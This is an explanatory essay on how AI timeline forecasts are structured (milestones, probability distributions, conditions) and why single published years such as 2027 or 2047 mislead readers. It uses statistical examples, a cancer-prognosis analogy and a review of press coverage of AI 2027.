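# Single-date AI forecasts: what readers infer from them, and whether forecasters should publish the full distribution

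## What an AI timeline forecast contains

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. Such estimates date back at least to the early 1970s, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American colleagues how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), itself a survey of experts, discusses his poll. Today forecasts come from large surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets, mathematical models of AI progress, and individuals who publish their own judgement. They are usually presented to the public as a single year.

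An AI timeline forecast contains a milestone, a distribution and sometimes conditions. The milestone is the ability whose arrival the forecaster is trying to date. The distribution gives the forecaster's probability for each possible arrival date, including the probability that the milestone never arrives. Conditions are things the forecaster assumes before giving any probabilities. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* quotes a question with all three parts, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom once put to experts. It told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress (the condition) and asked for the years by which they would give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance (three points on the distribution) of human-level machine intelligence (the milestone). The median answer for the 50% chance was 2050. Someone who hears only "experts expect it in 2050" learns one of the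 three points on the distribution, but not the milestone or the condition.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from January 2026 is out of date, but it is a better example than the later update because so many points on its probability curve are public. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts his 50% date at December 2030, and the philosopher Toby Ord read several more numbers off the published curve in Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues including Kokotajlo, gave the same milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before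 2028.

### The distribution

The probabilities are degrees of belief, because there are no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. When Kokotajlo's curve gives 27% to arrival by 2028, it means roughly that he would have thought 27 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the milestone came by then. Probabilities produced with a model are still degrees of belief. The AI Futures Project runs many simulations with different settings, but its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes only some of those settings as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. The forecasters then adjust the output by judgement. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, moved his median for AI that fully automates coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

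The two standard ways to draw a distribution over dates are a density curve and a cumulative curve. A density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around each date, and the area under it between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them. A cumulative curve shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each date, so it starts near zero and never falls. If T is the unknown arrival date, the cumulative curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and the density is its slope, f(t) = F′(t). Both curves contain the same information, but only the density has a visible peak that draws the eye to one year.

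A quantile is the date by which the cumulative curve reaches a given share of the probability. The 50% quantile is the median. The span from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile is the 80% interval, which leaves out a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one, with "never" counting as later. Ord also split Kokotajlo's probability by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything beyond. Together with the quantiles, the running totals of these figures give six points on the cumulative curve.

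| Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| Some point in 2027 | 10% |
| January 2029 | 28% |
| December 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| Some point after 2050 | 90% |

The mode is the single most likely year, where the density curve peaks. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, but he gave that year a probability of about 17% at most. His total probability of arrival by then was 27%, and at least 10 percentage points of that belonged to earlier years, since his 10% quantile fell in 2027.

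The median is the date that the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after. The year it falls in need not be especially likely. Kokotajlo's median fell in the 2029–2033 presidential term, to which he gave 35%, or about nine percentage points a year on average. Forecasters seldom quote the mean, the average of the possible dates, which has no finite value if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives.

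A distribution pooled from survey answers is harder to interpret than one person's, because its width reflects both each respondent's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them. Ord notes that in the largest surveys of AI researchers, the pooled 80% intervals run from years to centuries.

Experts' survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. A questionnaire can fix the year and ask for a probability ("how likely by 2040?") or fix the probability and ask for a year ("when does it reach 50%?"). A consistent respondent would give the same curve either way. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), experts gave very different answers to the two forms, which AI Futures Project cites as one reason to doubt that most of them had thought much about the question. The points on an expert's curve should therefore be treated as approximate.

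### Why the curve leans to the right

Kokotajlo's 10% date came three to four years before his median, and his 90% date came about twenty years or more after it. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed, meaning that most of the probability is clustered at earlier dates, with a long tail of later ones. Nearly every AI timeline has this shape, whether its author is known for expecting AI soon or late. In AI Futures Project's post of December 2025, Lifland's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for automated coding were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, so his 10% date was five years before the median and his 90% date more than fifty years after it. According to a review of timeline forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, the corresponding dates on the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2022 were 2025, 2039 and 2193 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything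 people can.

AI timeline forecasts tend to have a longer tail on the late side, mainly because the milestone cannot arrive in the past. If a forecaster's median is five years away, the milestone can arrive at most five years earlier than the median, but there is no limit on how much later it can arrive. Money, chips or electricity may run short, or some missing ability may turn out to be hard to develop. Kokotajlo named learning on the job and learning from little data as plausible obstacles. This skew appears when the uncertainty is large compared with the time left until the expected date, as it nearly always is for AI. Someone who expected a milestone in 2060, give or take two years, could have a symmetrical distribution.

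Uncertainty about speed also skews the forecast toward later dates. Suppose ten years of work remain at the present pace, but the true pace is equally likely to be double or half that. The work would then take either five years or twenty. The speed is off by a factor of two in both cases, but the work finishes five years early in one and ten years late in the other.

Kokotajlo's tail also reflects a view about what happens if the present boom ends. He gave a 72% chance that the milestone would not arrive by January 2029, and about half of that probability fell in the next four years. He gave a 37% chance that it would not arrive by January 2033, and only about a third of that fell in the four years after. So on his curve, if the milestone has not arrived by the early 2030s, it becomes less likely to arrive in any given period. That fits an argument in AI Futures Project's account of its model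 that the computing power, investment and labour that drive progress cannot keep growing at recent rates forever.

A forecast can also include some probability that the milestone never arrives. If a forecaster puts that at 15%, the cumulative curve levels off at 85%, and there is no 90% date to report. If it is more than half, there is no median either. It is hard to tell "never" from "very late" in published numbers. One model that Epoch AI reviewed, based mainly on how long researchers have tried without success, gives a 20% chance by 2100, and its median is listed only as "after 2100".

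In December 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of no AGI even in 2050 at about 6%, also without dividing it between "later" and "never". This fits badly with Ord's reading, which places the 90% quantile after 2050, because a 6% chance of no AGI by then implies that the forecast had already reached about 94%. The 6% was a round figure from informal reasoning, and Ord was reading a chart, so neither is precise enough to settle how much probability was in the tail.

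### The milestone

Changing the milestone can move a forecast's date further than most disagreements between forecasters do. It is hard to judge when an AI has met Kokotajlo's milestone of matching top experts, so AI Futures Project backs it with a test. The AI counts if, placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half the country's AI-relevant computing power.

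Forecasters give earlier dates for less demanding milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029, about a year before his median for matching top experts. Lifland's medians for the two milestones were about two and a half years apart. Both forecasters worked from the same model and evidence.

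The gap in the survey of AI researchers is much larger. The survey gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the 69-year difference to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That may be part of the reason, but according to AI Futures Project, the second question asked when all occupations would become fully *automatable*, which also sounds like a matter of capability. A machine that outperforms people at every task should not need another 69 years before it could do any job. More likely, much of the gap arose because respondents pictured different things when they read "tasks" and "occupations". Whatever the cause, a headline writer could accurately quote either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey.

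The vaguest milestones can even be in the past under one definition and in the future under another. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside it, but as they climb, there is no moment at which they clearly enter. He points to a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that the AI of the day already counted as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. He also quotes two medians for different milestones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of the thirteen-year gap is surely a real difference of opinion about AI, but the two dates alone are not enough to determine how much.

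### The conditions

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds, so a forecaster can honestly give one probability with the condition and another without it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, but also sees a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which they think would rule out arrival by 2030. Their overall chance of arrival by 2030 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and their overall median is later than 2030.

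Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about whether their earlier forecasts described what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Their supplementary material implied the first, but some of them had explicitly assumed the second. From August 2026 onwards, they adopted the "as fast as technically feasible" condition. As a result, nobody can now say with confidence how much of the late tail of Kokotajlo's January curve reflects technical difficulty and how much, if any, reflects governments or companies choosing to slow down.

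In early 2026, a reader could easily have seen a forecast like this reported only as "2030", without the probability distribution, the definition of the event or the conditions assumed, and would have had to guess the rest. The remaining questions are what readers infer from a single date, whether they infer it well, and what a forecaster who has the full distribution owes to readers who will see only the year.

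## What a single date tells a reader and what it leaves open

Readers can't infer anything from "AI by 2030" until they know which feature of the forecaster's probability curve 2030 is, such as its peak, median or mean. Most AI timelines have a long tail of later dates, so these can be years apart. A forecaster with the lognormal curve in the worked example below could honestly publish any of three dates: the most likely moment of arrival, about fourteen months away; the median, five years away; or the mean, a little over ten years away.

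### Kinds of published date

The best-known date in the field, 2027, was a mode. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In a reply to readers on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo gave his median at the time as 2028 and Lifland's as the early 2030s. Journalists later compared the mode with newer medians as if they were the same kind of number.

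The year 2027 was also the date of an illustrative story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, first up to mid-2025 and then through to the ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They describe the result as one of many possible futures. A story written this way can place events too early even when every step is the writer's best guess.

Suppose a milestone needs four steps in sequence, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who picks the most likely duration for each step has the milestone arriving after four years. But if the steps are independent, the total is that short only about 6% of the time, and it can't be shorter. The median total is seven years and the most likely total is eight, so picking the most likely duration for each step doesn't give the most likely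 date. The gap shrinks if a fast first step makes the later ones likely to be fast too. It is hard to say how much this affected *AI 2027*, because its writers also had a separate forecast of the arrival date, and the mode of that forecast fell in the same year as the arrival in the story.

A published date can also be the output of a model. AI Futures Project distinguishes the median arrival date from the "arrival date with median parameters". To get the first, the forecasters run many simulations, drawing each uncertain input from its whole range, and take the middle result. To get the second, they run the model once with every input set to its middle value. The group says the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

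A single run with every input at its median can give a date earlier or later than the median of the simulations. The two dates match when only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date the same way. With several uncertain inputs, the result depends on how the model combines them. Suppose AI developers must clear two hurdles in sequence, each with a median of five years and a long late tail (an exponential curve, explained below). The single run gives ten years, but the median of the simulations is about twelve, because a bad delay at one hurdle adds more time than a quick success can save. If there are instead two independent routes to the milestone with the same five-year medians, and either is enough, the single run gives five years. The median of the simulations is then two and a half years, because the milestone arrives as soon as the quicker route succeeds.

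A forecast's date can depend more on the method than on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the inputs. In a November 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues estimated when the "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A simple extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, had a median of February 2027. Extrapolating the speedup that AI companies' staff report from using AI gave mid-2028.

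A model's date may differ from the forecaster's own. Lifland expected the automated coder later than his model did, but he moved the model's date for AI matching top experts about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project reported that he thought the model was too slow at that stage because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

Some published medians are reconstructed from other estimates. The group's history of its members' views lists Kokotajlo's 2018 median for AGI as 2070. He had actually recorded a 30% chance by 2040, which, according to the post, "maybe means something like 2070 median". That is a reasonable guess, but an exponential curve through the same point would have its median around 2061.

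Dates from AI companies are the hardest to place on a curve, because a company may be stating a forecast, a plan or a target for its own staff. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6% under its own definition, which makes the company's date roughly the 6% quantile of that forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress. He found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most other forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. His rule of thumb is that what a company leader predicted would happen in six months would have taken six to eighteen months. If that holds, a company's date is closer to the early end of a range than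 to a median.

### Why forecasters pick different numbers

A forecaster asked for a "best guess" may give the mean, median or mode of their distribution, or some other number. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters provides some direct evidence on this, because it asks its members both for single predictions of growth and inflation and for their probabilities over ranges of values. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared the two in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* and found that most of the single predictions were close to the centre of the same forecaster's distribution. Those that differed tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode.

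This is only mildly reassuring about AI dates, because "close to the centre" is a useful finding when the mean, median and mode are close together, and on a skewed timeline they are not. It is also unclear which way a similar bias would push an AI forecast, since a company seeking investment would welcome an early date and someone who fears the technology would not.

A forecaster can also have a good reason to choose a number other than the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that no single number is best until someone specifies a loss function, which is a rule for how heavily to penalize different errors. If T is the unknown arrival date and L(x, T) is the penalty for naming the date x, the best date is the x that minimizes the expected penalty, E[L(x, T)].

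The date that minimizes the expected error in years is the median. Moving the named date one day later adds a day to the error if the milestone comes before the date and removes a day if it comes after. The move therefore reduces the expected error as long as the milestone is more likely to come after the date than before it, which stops being true at the median. If the aim is to minimize the expected squared error instead, a miss of twenty years counts a hundred times as much as a miss of two, so the long tail moves the best date later, to the mean.

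*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) also lists a rule that applies the same penalty to every miss larger than a set margin. Under that rule, the best date is the middle of the likeliest window, and it approaches the mode as the margin shrinks.

Suppose also that each year of being unprepared for AI does nine times as much harm as each year of having prepared too soon. Moving the named date a day later then adds nine units of harm if the milestone has already arrived by that date, and removes one unit if it has not. Expected harm is lowest where the chance of arrival by the named date is one in ten, so the best date for planning is the 10% quantile. The table applies each rule to the lognormal curve with its median five years away.

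| Cost of an error | Best single date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Squared size of the error | Mean | 10.3 |
| Size of the error | Median | 5.0 |
| Same penalty for any miss beyond a tiny margin | Mode | 1.2 |
| Being unprepared costs nine times as much as preparing early | 10% quantile | 1.1 |

Four people with identical beliefs could therefore publish four dates, and a reader would probably take them to disagree about AI.

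The same problem arises when comparing forecasters. Gneiting simulated three people predicting a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the price and always gave the correct mean. An "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, but the pessimist did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist won on a measure of error relative to the forecast. The statistician had the best information but lost on those two measures because the mean is the wrong number for them. A forecaster with the same knowledge who chose the best number for each measure matched or beat everyone on all of them. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a single number should either announce the scoring rule beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.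 A year published without saying which quantity it represents meets neither condition.

### What a median fixes

If the forecaster says that the date is a median, the reader knows one point on the cumulative curve, a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived by that date. Because the curve never falls, the chance is between 0 and 50% for any earlier date and between 50% and 100% for any later one.

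A reader cannot tighten those limits without more information. Two forecasters could both have a median of December 2030, even if one is almost sure that the milestone will arrive within weeks of that date and the other gives 49% to the next few months, 49% to the next century and 2% to the weeks around December 2030. Probably nobody holds the second view, but a reader who rules it out is relying on an assumption about how forecasters think, not on the median.

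A reader learns even less from a mode, which only means that no other single year is more likely. If the mode is the fifth year from now, each of the four earlier years could be almost as likely, putting nearly 80% of the probability before the forecaster's date. Or the fifth year could have a 1% chance, with almost all the rest spread over the following century. Stating the mode's probability helps. Kokotajlo's mode in January 2026 had a probability of at most about 17%, so a reader given only that number would know that he expected some other year.

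A mean is more informative than a median about very late dates. If the mean wait is five years, the chance of waiting twenty years or more is at most 5/20, or 25%, by Markov's inequality, because a higher chance would by itself push the mean above five. With a median of five years, the chance could be as high as 50%. But a mean is of little use for AI forecasts, because most forecasters allow some chance of "never", which makes the mean infinite.

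Real forecasts usually have smoother curves than these extremes. The four curves below have ordinary shapes and show how much forecasts can still differ with the same median, five years away.

- The normal curve is the familiar symmetrical bell. With a standard deviation of two years, it suits a project that is on schedule, give or take a couple of years. (Strictly, it puts about 0.6% of its probability in the past, which makes no difference here.)
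- The exponential curve describes an event that is equally likely to happen in any year, given that it has not happened yet. With a five-year median, that chance is about 13% a year.
- The lognormal curve suits someone who is unsure of the wait by some factor, rather than by some number of years. Its spread, called sigma, is 1.2 here, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 3.3.
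- The last curve gives a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives and spreads the other 80% exponentially.

| Curve | Arrival within 2 years | After 20 years, or never | 10% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7% | about 0% | 2.4 years | 7.6 years |
| Exponential | 24% | 6% | 0.8 years | 16.6 years |
| Lognormal | 22% | 12% | 1.1 years | 23.3 years |
| 20% never, otherwise exponential | 26% | 22% | 0.7 years | none |

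A headline would give the same year for all four forecasts, but their chance of arrival within two years ranges from 7% to 26%. That difference could easily decide whether a government treats preparation as urgent. The chance of a wait of more than twenty years ranges from almost zero to more than 20%, which matters to someone choosing a career or a pension.

Even a reader who guessed the near-term risk correctly could not use it to work out the chance of a very late arrival or none. The exponential curve and the curve with a 20% chance of "never" are almost identical over the next two years, but their chances of a very late arrival or none differ by a factor of more than three.

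### What a second and third date add

Adding the 10% and 90% dates to the median gives a reader three points on the cumulative probability curve. The chance of arrival is at most 10% by any date before the 10% date, and at least 90% by any date after the 90% date. Between the 10% date and the median, it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and between the median and the 90% date, anywhere from 50% to 90%.

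How much the 10% and 90% dates help a reader depends on where they fall. On the normal curve, they are 2.4 and 7.6 years away, so the chances of arrival within two years and of a wait of more than twenty are each at most 10%, which is enough to answer most practical questions. On the lognormal curve, they are 1.1 and 23.3 years away. Both two years and twenty years fall between them, so a reader can conclude only that each chance is between 10% and 50%. Adding the 25% and 75% dates, which are about 2.2 and 11.2 years away, narrows both ranges to between 10% and 25%. The true chances are 22% for arrival within two years and 12% for a wait of more than twenty.

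Still, the distance between the dates is useful. Someone who sees a 90% date of 23 years knows that the forecaster is not describing a project on schedule. On the fourth curve, the forecaster would have to report that there is no 90% date, and readers would learn that the event might never happen, which the median does not show.

A reader who assumes that a forecast is lognormal can work out the whole distribution from two quantiles, and can use a third quantile to test the assumption. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding shows why the test is useful. His 10% date was mid-2027, about a year and a half away, and his median was mid-2032, about six and a half years away. A lognormal curve fitted to those two dates puts the 90% date around 2054, about thirty years earlier than his actual 90% date of 2085.

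Attaching the spread from an old forecast to a new median is also risky, because the distance from the median to the tail can change when the median moves. In replies to readers, forecasters at AI Futures Project wrote that if AI seemed to be arriving later than they had expected, they might become less confident about the date, and their uncertainty would then extend over more years in the late tail.

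### The doctors' rule

Cancer doctors have partly solved a similar problem. When a patient asks how long they have left, the doctor knows the median survival time of patients with the same disease. If survival curves tend to have the same shape, the doctor can estimate the rest of the curve by multiplying the median by fixed numbers.

The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould faced this problem as a patient. In July 1982 he learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer with a median survival of eight months after diagnosis. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, a reprint of an earlier essay, Gould (2013) suspected that most people would take this to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months". But half of all patients live longer than the median, and he reasoned that he had a good chance of being in that half because he was young, his cancer had been found relatively early,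 and he had access to excellent treatment. He also worked out that the survival curve had to be right-skewed, because no patient could die more than eight months before the median but some could outlive it by years. Most AI timelines are right-skewed for the same reason.

He had worked that out by logic, but he needed records of other patients to learn how long the tail was. They showed that a small number lived for several years beyond the median. He added that any such distribution applies only to "a prescribed set of circumstances", in this case conventional treatment. He was on an experimental treatment, which might put him on a different curve. He died in 2002, twenty years after the diagnosis. His survival does not show that his reading was right, since one such case could come from almost any curve, but his argument did not depend on how long he lived.

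Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, turned this reasoning into a rule. Oncologists in Sydney estimated survival times for 102 patients with incurable cancer. Only 29% of the estimates were within a third of the actual survival time, but about half the patients outlived their estimate, as they should if it is a median. The actual survival times closely followed an exponential curve, on which every quantile is a fixed multiple of the median. Stockler and colleagues therefore suggested half to double the median as the typical range, about a sixth of the median as the worst case, and three to four times the median as the best case.

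Under an exponential curve, 46% of cases fall between half and double the median. In the study, 61% of patients did, so the match was rough. Stockler and colleagues called the good overall fit "fortuitous", and they had estimates for only half of the eligible patients.

Later tests used slightly different multiples: a quarter of the median for the worst case and three times the median for the best. *How long have I got?* (2011) applied them to 36 trials with 13,083 women who were starting chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer. The multiples for the typical range and the best case came close to the actual values on at least 95% of the survival curves, compared with 73% for the worst-case multiple. *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022) tested the rule on new patients whose doctors had made their estimates in advance. Of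 222 patients, about 7% died within the worst-case time, 51% lived for between half and double the estimate, and 13% lived at least three times as long as the estimate. These results are close to the roughly 10%, 50% and 10% that the rule implies.

The rule did much worse when the treatment changed. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, tested the multiples on newer therapies for skin cancer. For immunotherapy, which helps the patient's immune system attack the cancer, the worst-case multiple failed in all ten of the patient groups where the researchers could check it. More patients died early, relative to the median, than the rule predicted, and a sixth of the median was a better estimate of the worst case than a quarter. Immunotherapy had changed the shape of the survival curve, and no trial had followed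 its patients long enough to show the late part of the curve, so the researchers couldn't check the best case.

### Applying the rule to AI

Several published AI forecasts include enough dates to check whether the same multiples would reproduce them. For each forecast, the table shows the time until the 10% and 90% dates as multiples of the time until the median, all counted from when the forecaster made the forecast.

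| Forecast or rule | 10% date ÷ median | 90% date ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' rule | 0.25 | 3 |
| Exact exponential curve | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Kokotajlo, matching top experts, January 2026 | 0.2–0.4 | about 5 or more |
| Lifland, automated coder, December 2025 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Metaculus, AGI, October 2022 | 0.2 | 10 |

A reader who knew only the median, and placed the 10% date a quarter of the way to it, would have been roughly right about all three forecasts. An exponential curve with Kokotajlo's median also fits the middle of his forecast. It gives a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033 and 79% by January 2037, while his own figures were 63% and 76%.

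The late multiple would have put Lifland's 90% date in about 2045, forty years too early. One likely reason is that these forecasters are unsure whether present methods are enough. If they are, AI arrives soon, and if not, it may take many decades. A mixture of fast and slow curves has a longer tail than a single exponential. Stockler and colleagues similarly observed that a more mixed group of patients should have a survival curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens.

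Three forecasts are too few to support a rule for reproducing forecasters' curves, and even a rule that worked would not show that the curves were right. A doctor can work from the median alone because the rest of the curve is already known from thousands of earlier patients. A milestone such as AI that matches top experts at everything arrives only once, so there are no earlier arrivals to plot. When it does arrive, its date will be a single point consistent with almost any of the competing curves.

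A reader can borrow the shape of the distribution from other cases, such as the time other technologies took to develop or the errors in earlier AI forecasts. This is better than nothing, but the reader has to choose which cases count as similar, and different choices give different tails. Todd's rule of thumb is in effect a set of multiples, from one to three times the stated wait, based on company leaders' predictions over eighteen months. The superforecasters he scored erred in the opposite direction over the same period, so their predictions would give different multiples. Eighteen months of predictions also can't show how long a tail to attach to a milestone that might be decades away.

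## How forecasts about AI get reduced to one year

The forecasters behind the 2027 and 2047 headlines about AI had published ranges, so readers didn't need to estimate the uncertainty from other technologies. The year 2027 came from the scenario *AI 2027*, which has one year in its title and most of its uncertainty in footnotes and supplements. The year 2047 came from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Its analysts averaged many individual probability curves, and journalists reported the year in which the average crossed 50%.

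### Why the authors set the story in 2027

AI 2027 took its year from Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. According to AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts, his median had been 2027 since late 2022 and was still 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. The team used his date because it wanted the scenario to represent his view rather than a compromise between the authors. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic that AI that had mastered a benchmark of research tasks would still have several gaps to cross before it could do the real job.

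The team published on 3 April 2025, so the draft was nearly finished when Kokotajlo changed his mind. He later said that they considered pushing the whole story back by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and wouldn't change the implications. He said they would have rewritten it if their modelling had made 2027 look implausible. They kept the date, which was now his mode and no longer his median.

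His colleagues mostly had later medians, and Lifland's for AGI was 2031. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the forum LessWrong, observed that nobody involved, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to move as fast as in the story. But in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said that basically everyone on the team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

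Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, described the date differently in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. The most likely year could still be 2027, because a right-skewed curve peaks early. On the lognormal curve with a sigma of 1.2, only about 12% of the probability comes before the peak.

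### What the authors disclosed at launch

Anyone who looked beyond the title could find the later dates. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 was in the site's first footnote, and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement on the same site, gave medians and 80% intervals for the arrival of the "superhuman coder", which the story places in early 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

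| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The supplement's summary has no row for Kokotajlo, although his view had set the story's date. It does include the output of two models, which had medians of 2027 and 2028 with Lifland's settings. Lifland put his own median later than both, partly because he thought the models might rest on confused thinking or leave things out. A journalist looking in the supplement for "the forecast" could therefore have quoted 2027, 2028, 2030 or 2033, all of which were medians for the same milestone.

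On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the mode to the main page, but they left the medians out of its text. A reader would have learned from the note that 2027 shouldn't be compared with a new median, but would have had to look elsewhere for the number to use instead.

### How the press reported the update

At the end of December 2025, AI Futures Project announced a new model, which it said put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did. This at least compared one model with another, though the milestone also changed from the superhuman coder to the "automated coder", which the group considers somewhat easier to reach. In January 2026, several newspapers reported the announcement as a retreat from 2027.

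The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened with the news that a leading expert had rolled back his timeline for AI doom. It did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But it then contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s as dates for AI that codes by itself, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication, so readers had both the wrong starting point and its correction.

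The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's newer date of "around 2030". It then reported, in one sentence, a delay of about three years and a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence. The scenario has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027, so a three-year delay would move it to about 2030. Readers could reconcile the two figures only if they knew that they came from different comparisons.

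Both papers at least mentioned that 2027 was a most likely year. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, an article for the business magazine Inc, Sheridan (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. Even in the story, AI doesn't kill anyone on that scale until 2030, and only in one of the two endings. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put the chance that an AI with goals of its own would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said that many of the scenario's authors had been close to 50% when they wrote it. The Daily Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

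The Guardian and Independent headlines dropped the range and also changed the milestone. The December update gave dates for automated coding, AI that matches top experts, and superintelligence, but not for human extinction. Both articles pointed this out, but their headlines were about the destruction of humanity and a "last technology".

In its reply, AI Futures Project also criticized coverage in the Washington Post. It sorted the mistakes into three groups:

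- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is at its median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four papers presented the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings.

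Comparing a mode with a median exaggerated the change more than anything else did. Inc's two dates for superintelligence, April 2027 and 2034, are about seven years apart. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by between two and three years since publication, and his most likely year had moved by about one.

The mix-up over the website made this worse. The 2034 date probably came from the default display, which used Lifland's settings, not Kokotajlo's. Lifland's own median for superintelligence was slightly later, about 2036. An explanation at the top left of the page identified the settings as Lifland's, but he thinks journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo because Kokotajlo is better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

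AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison "wrong, but tricky", because the group hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because a fair comparison would set median against median or mode against mode, and the group had made a figure needed for each hard to find. The journalists had less excuse for implying that the authors were confident about 2027, since the group had stated its uncertainty on the site from the start and the November note had been on the main page for weeks. The group wrote to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

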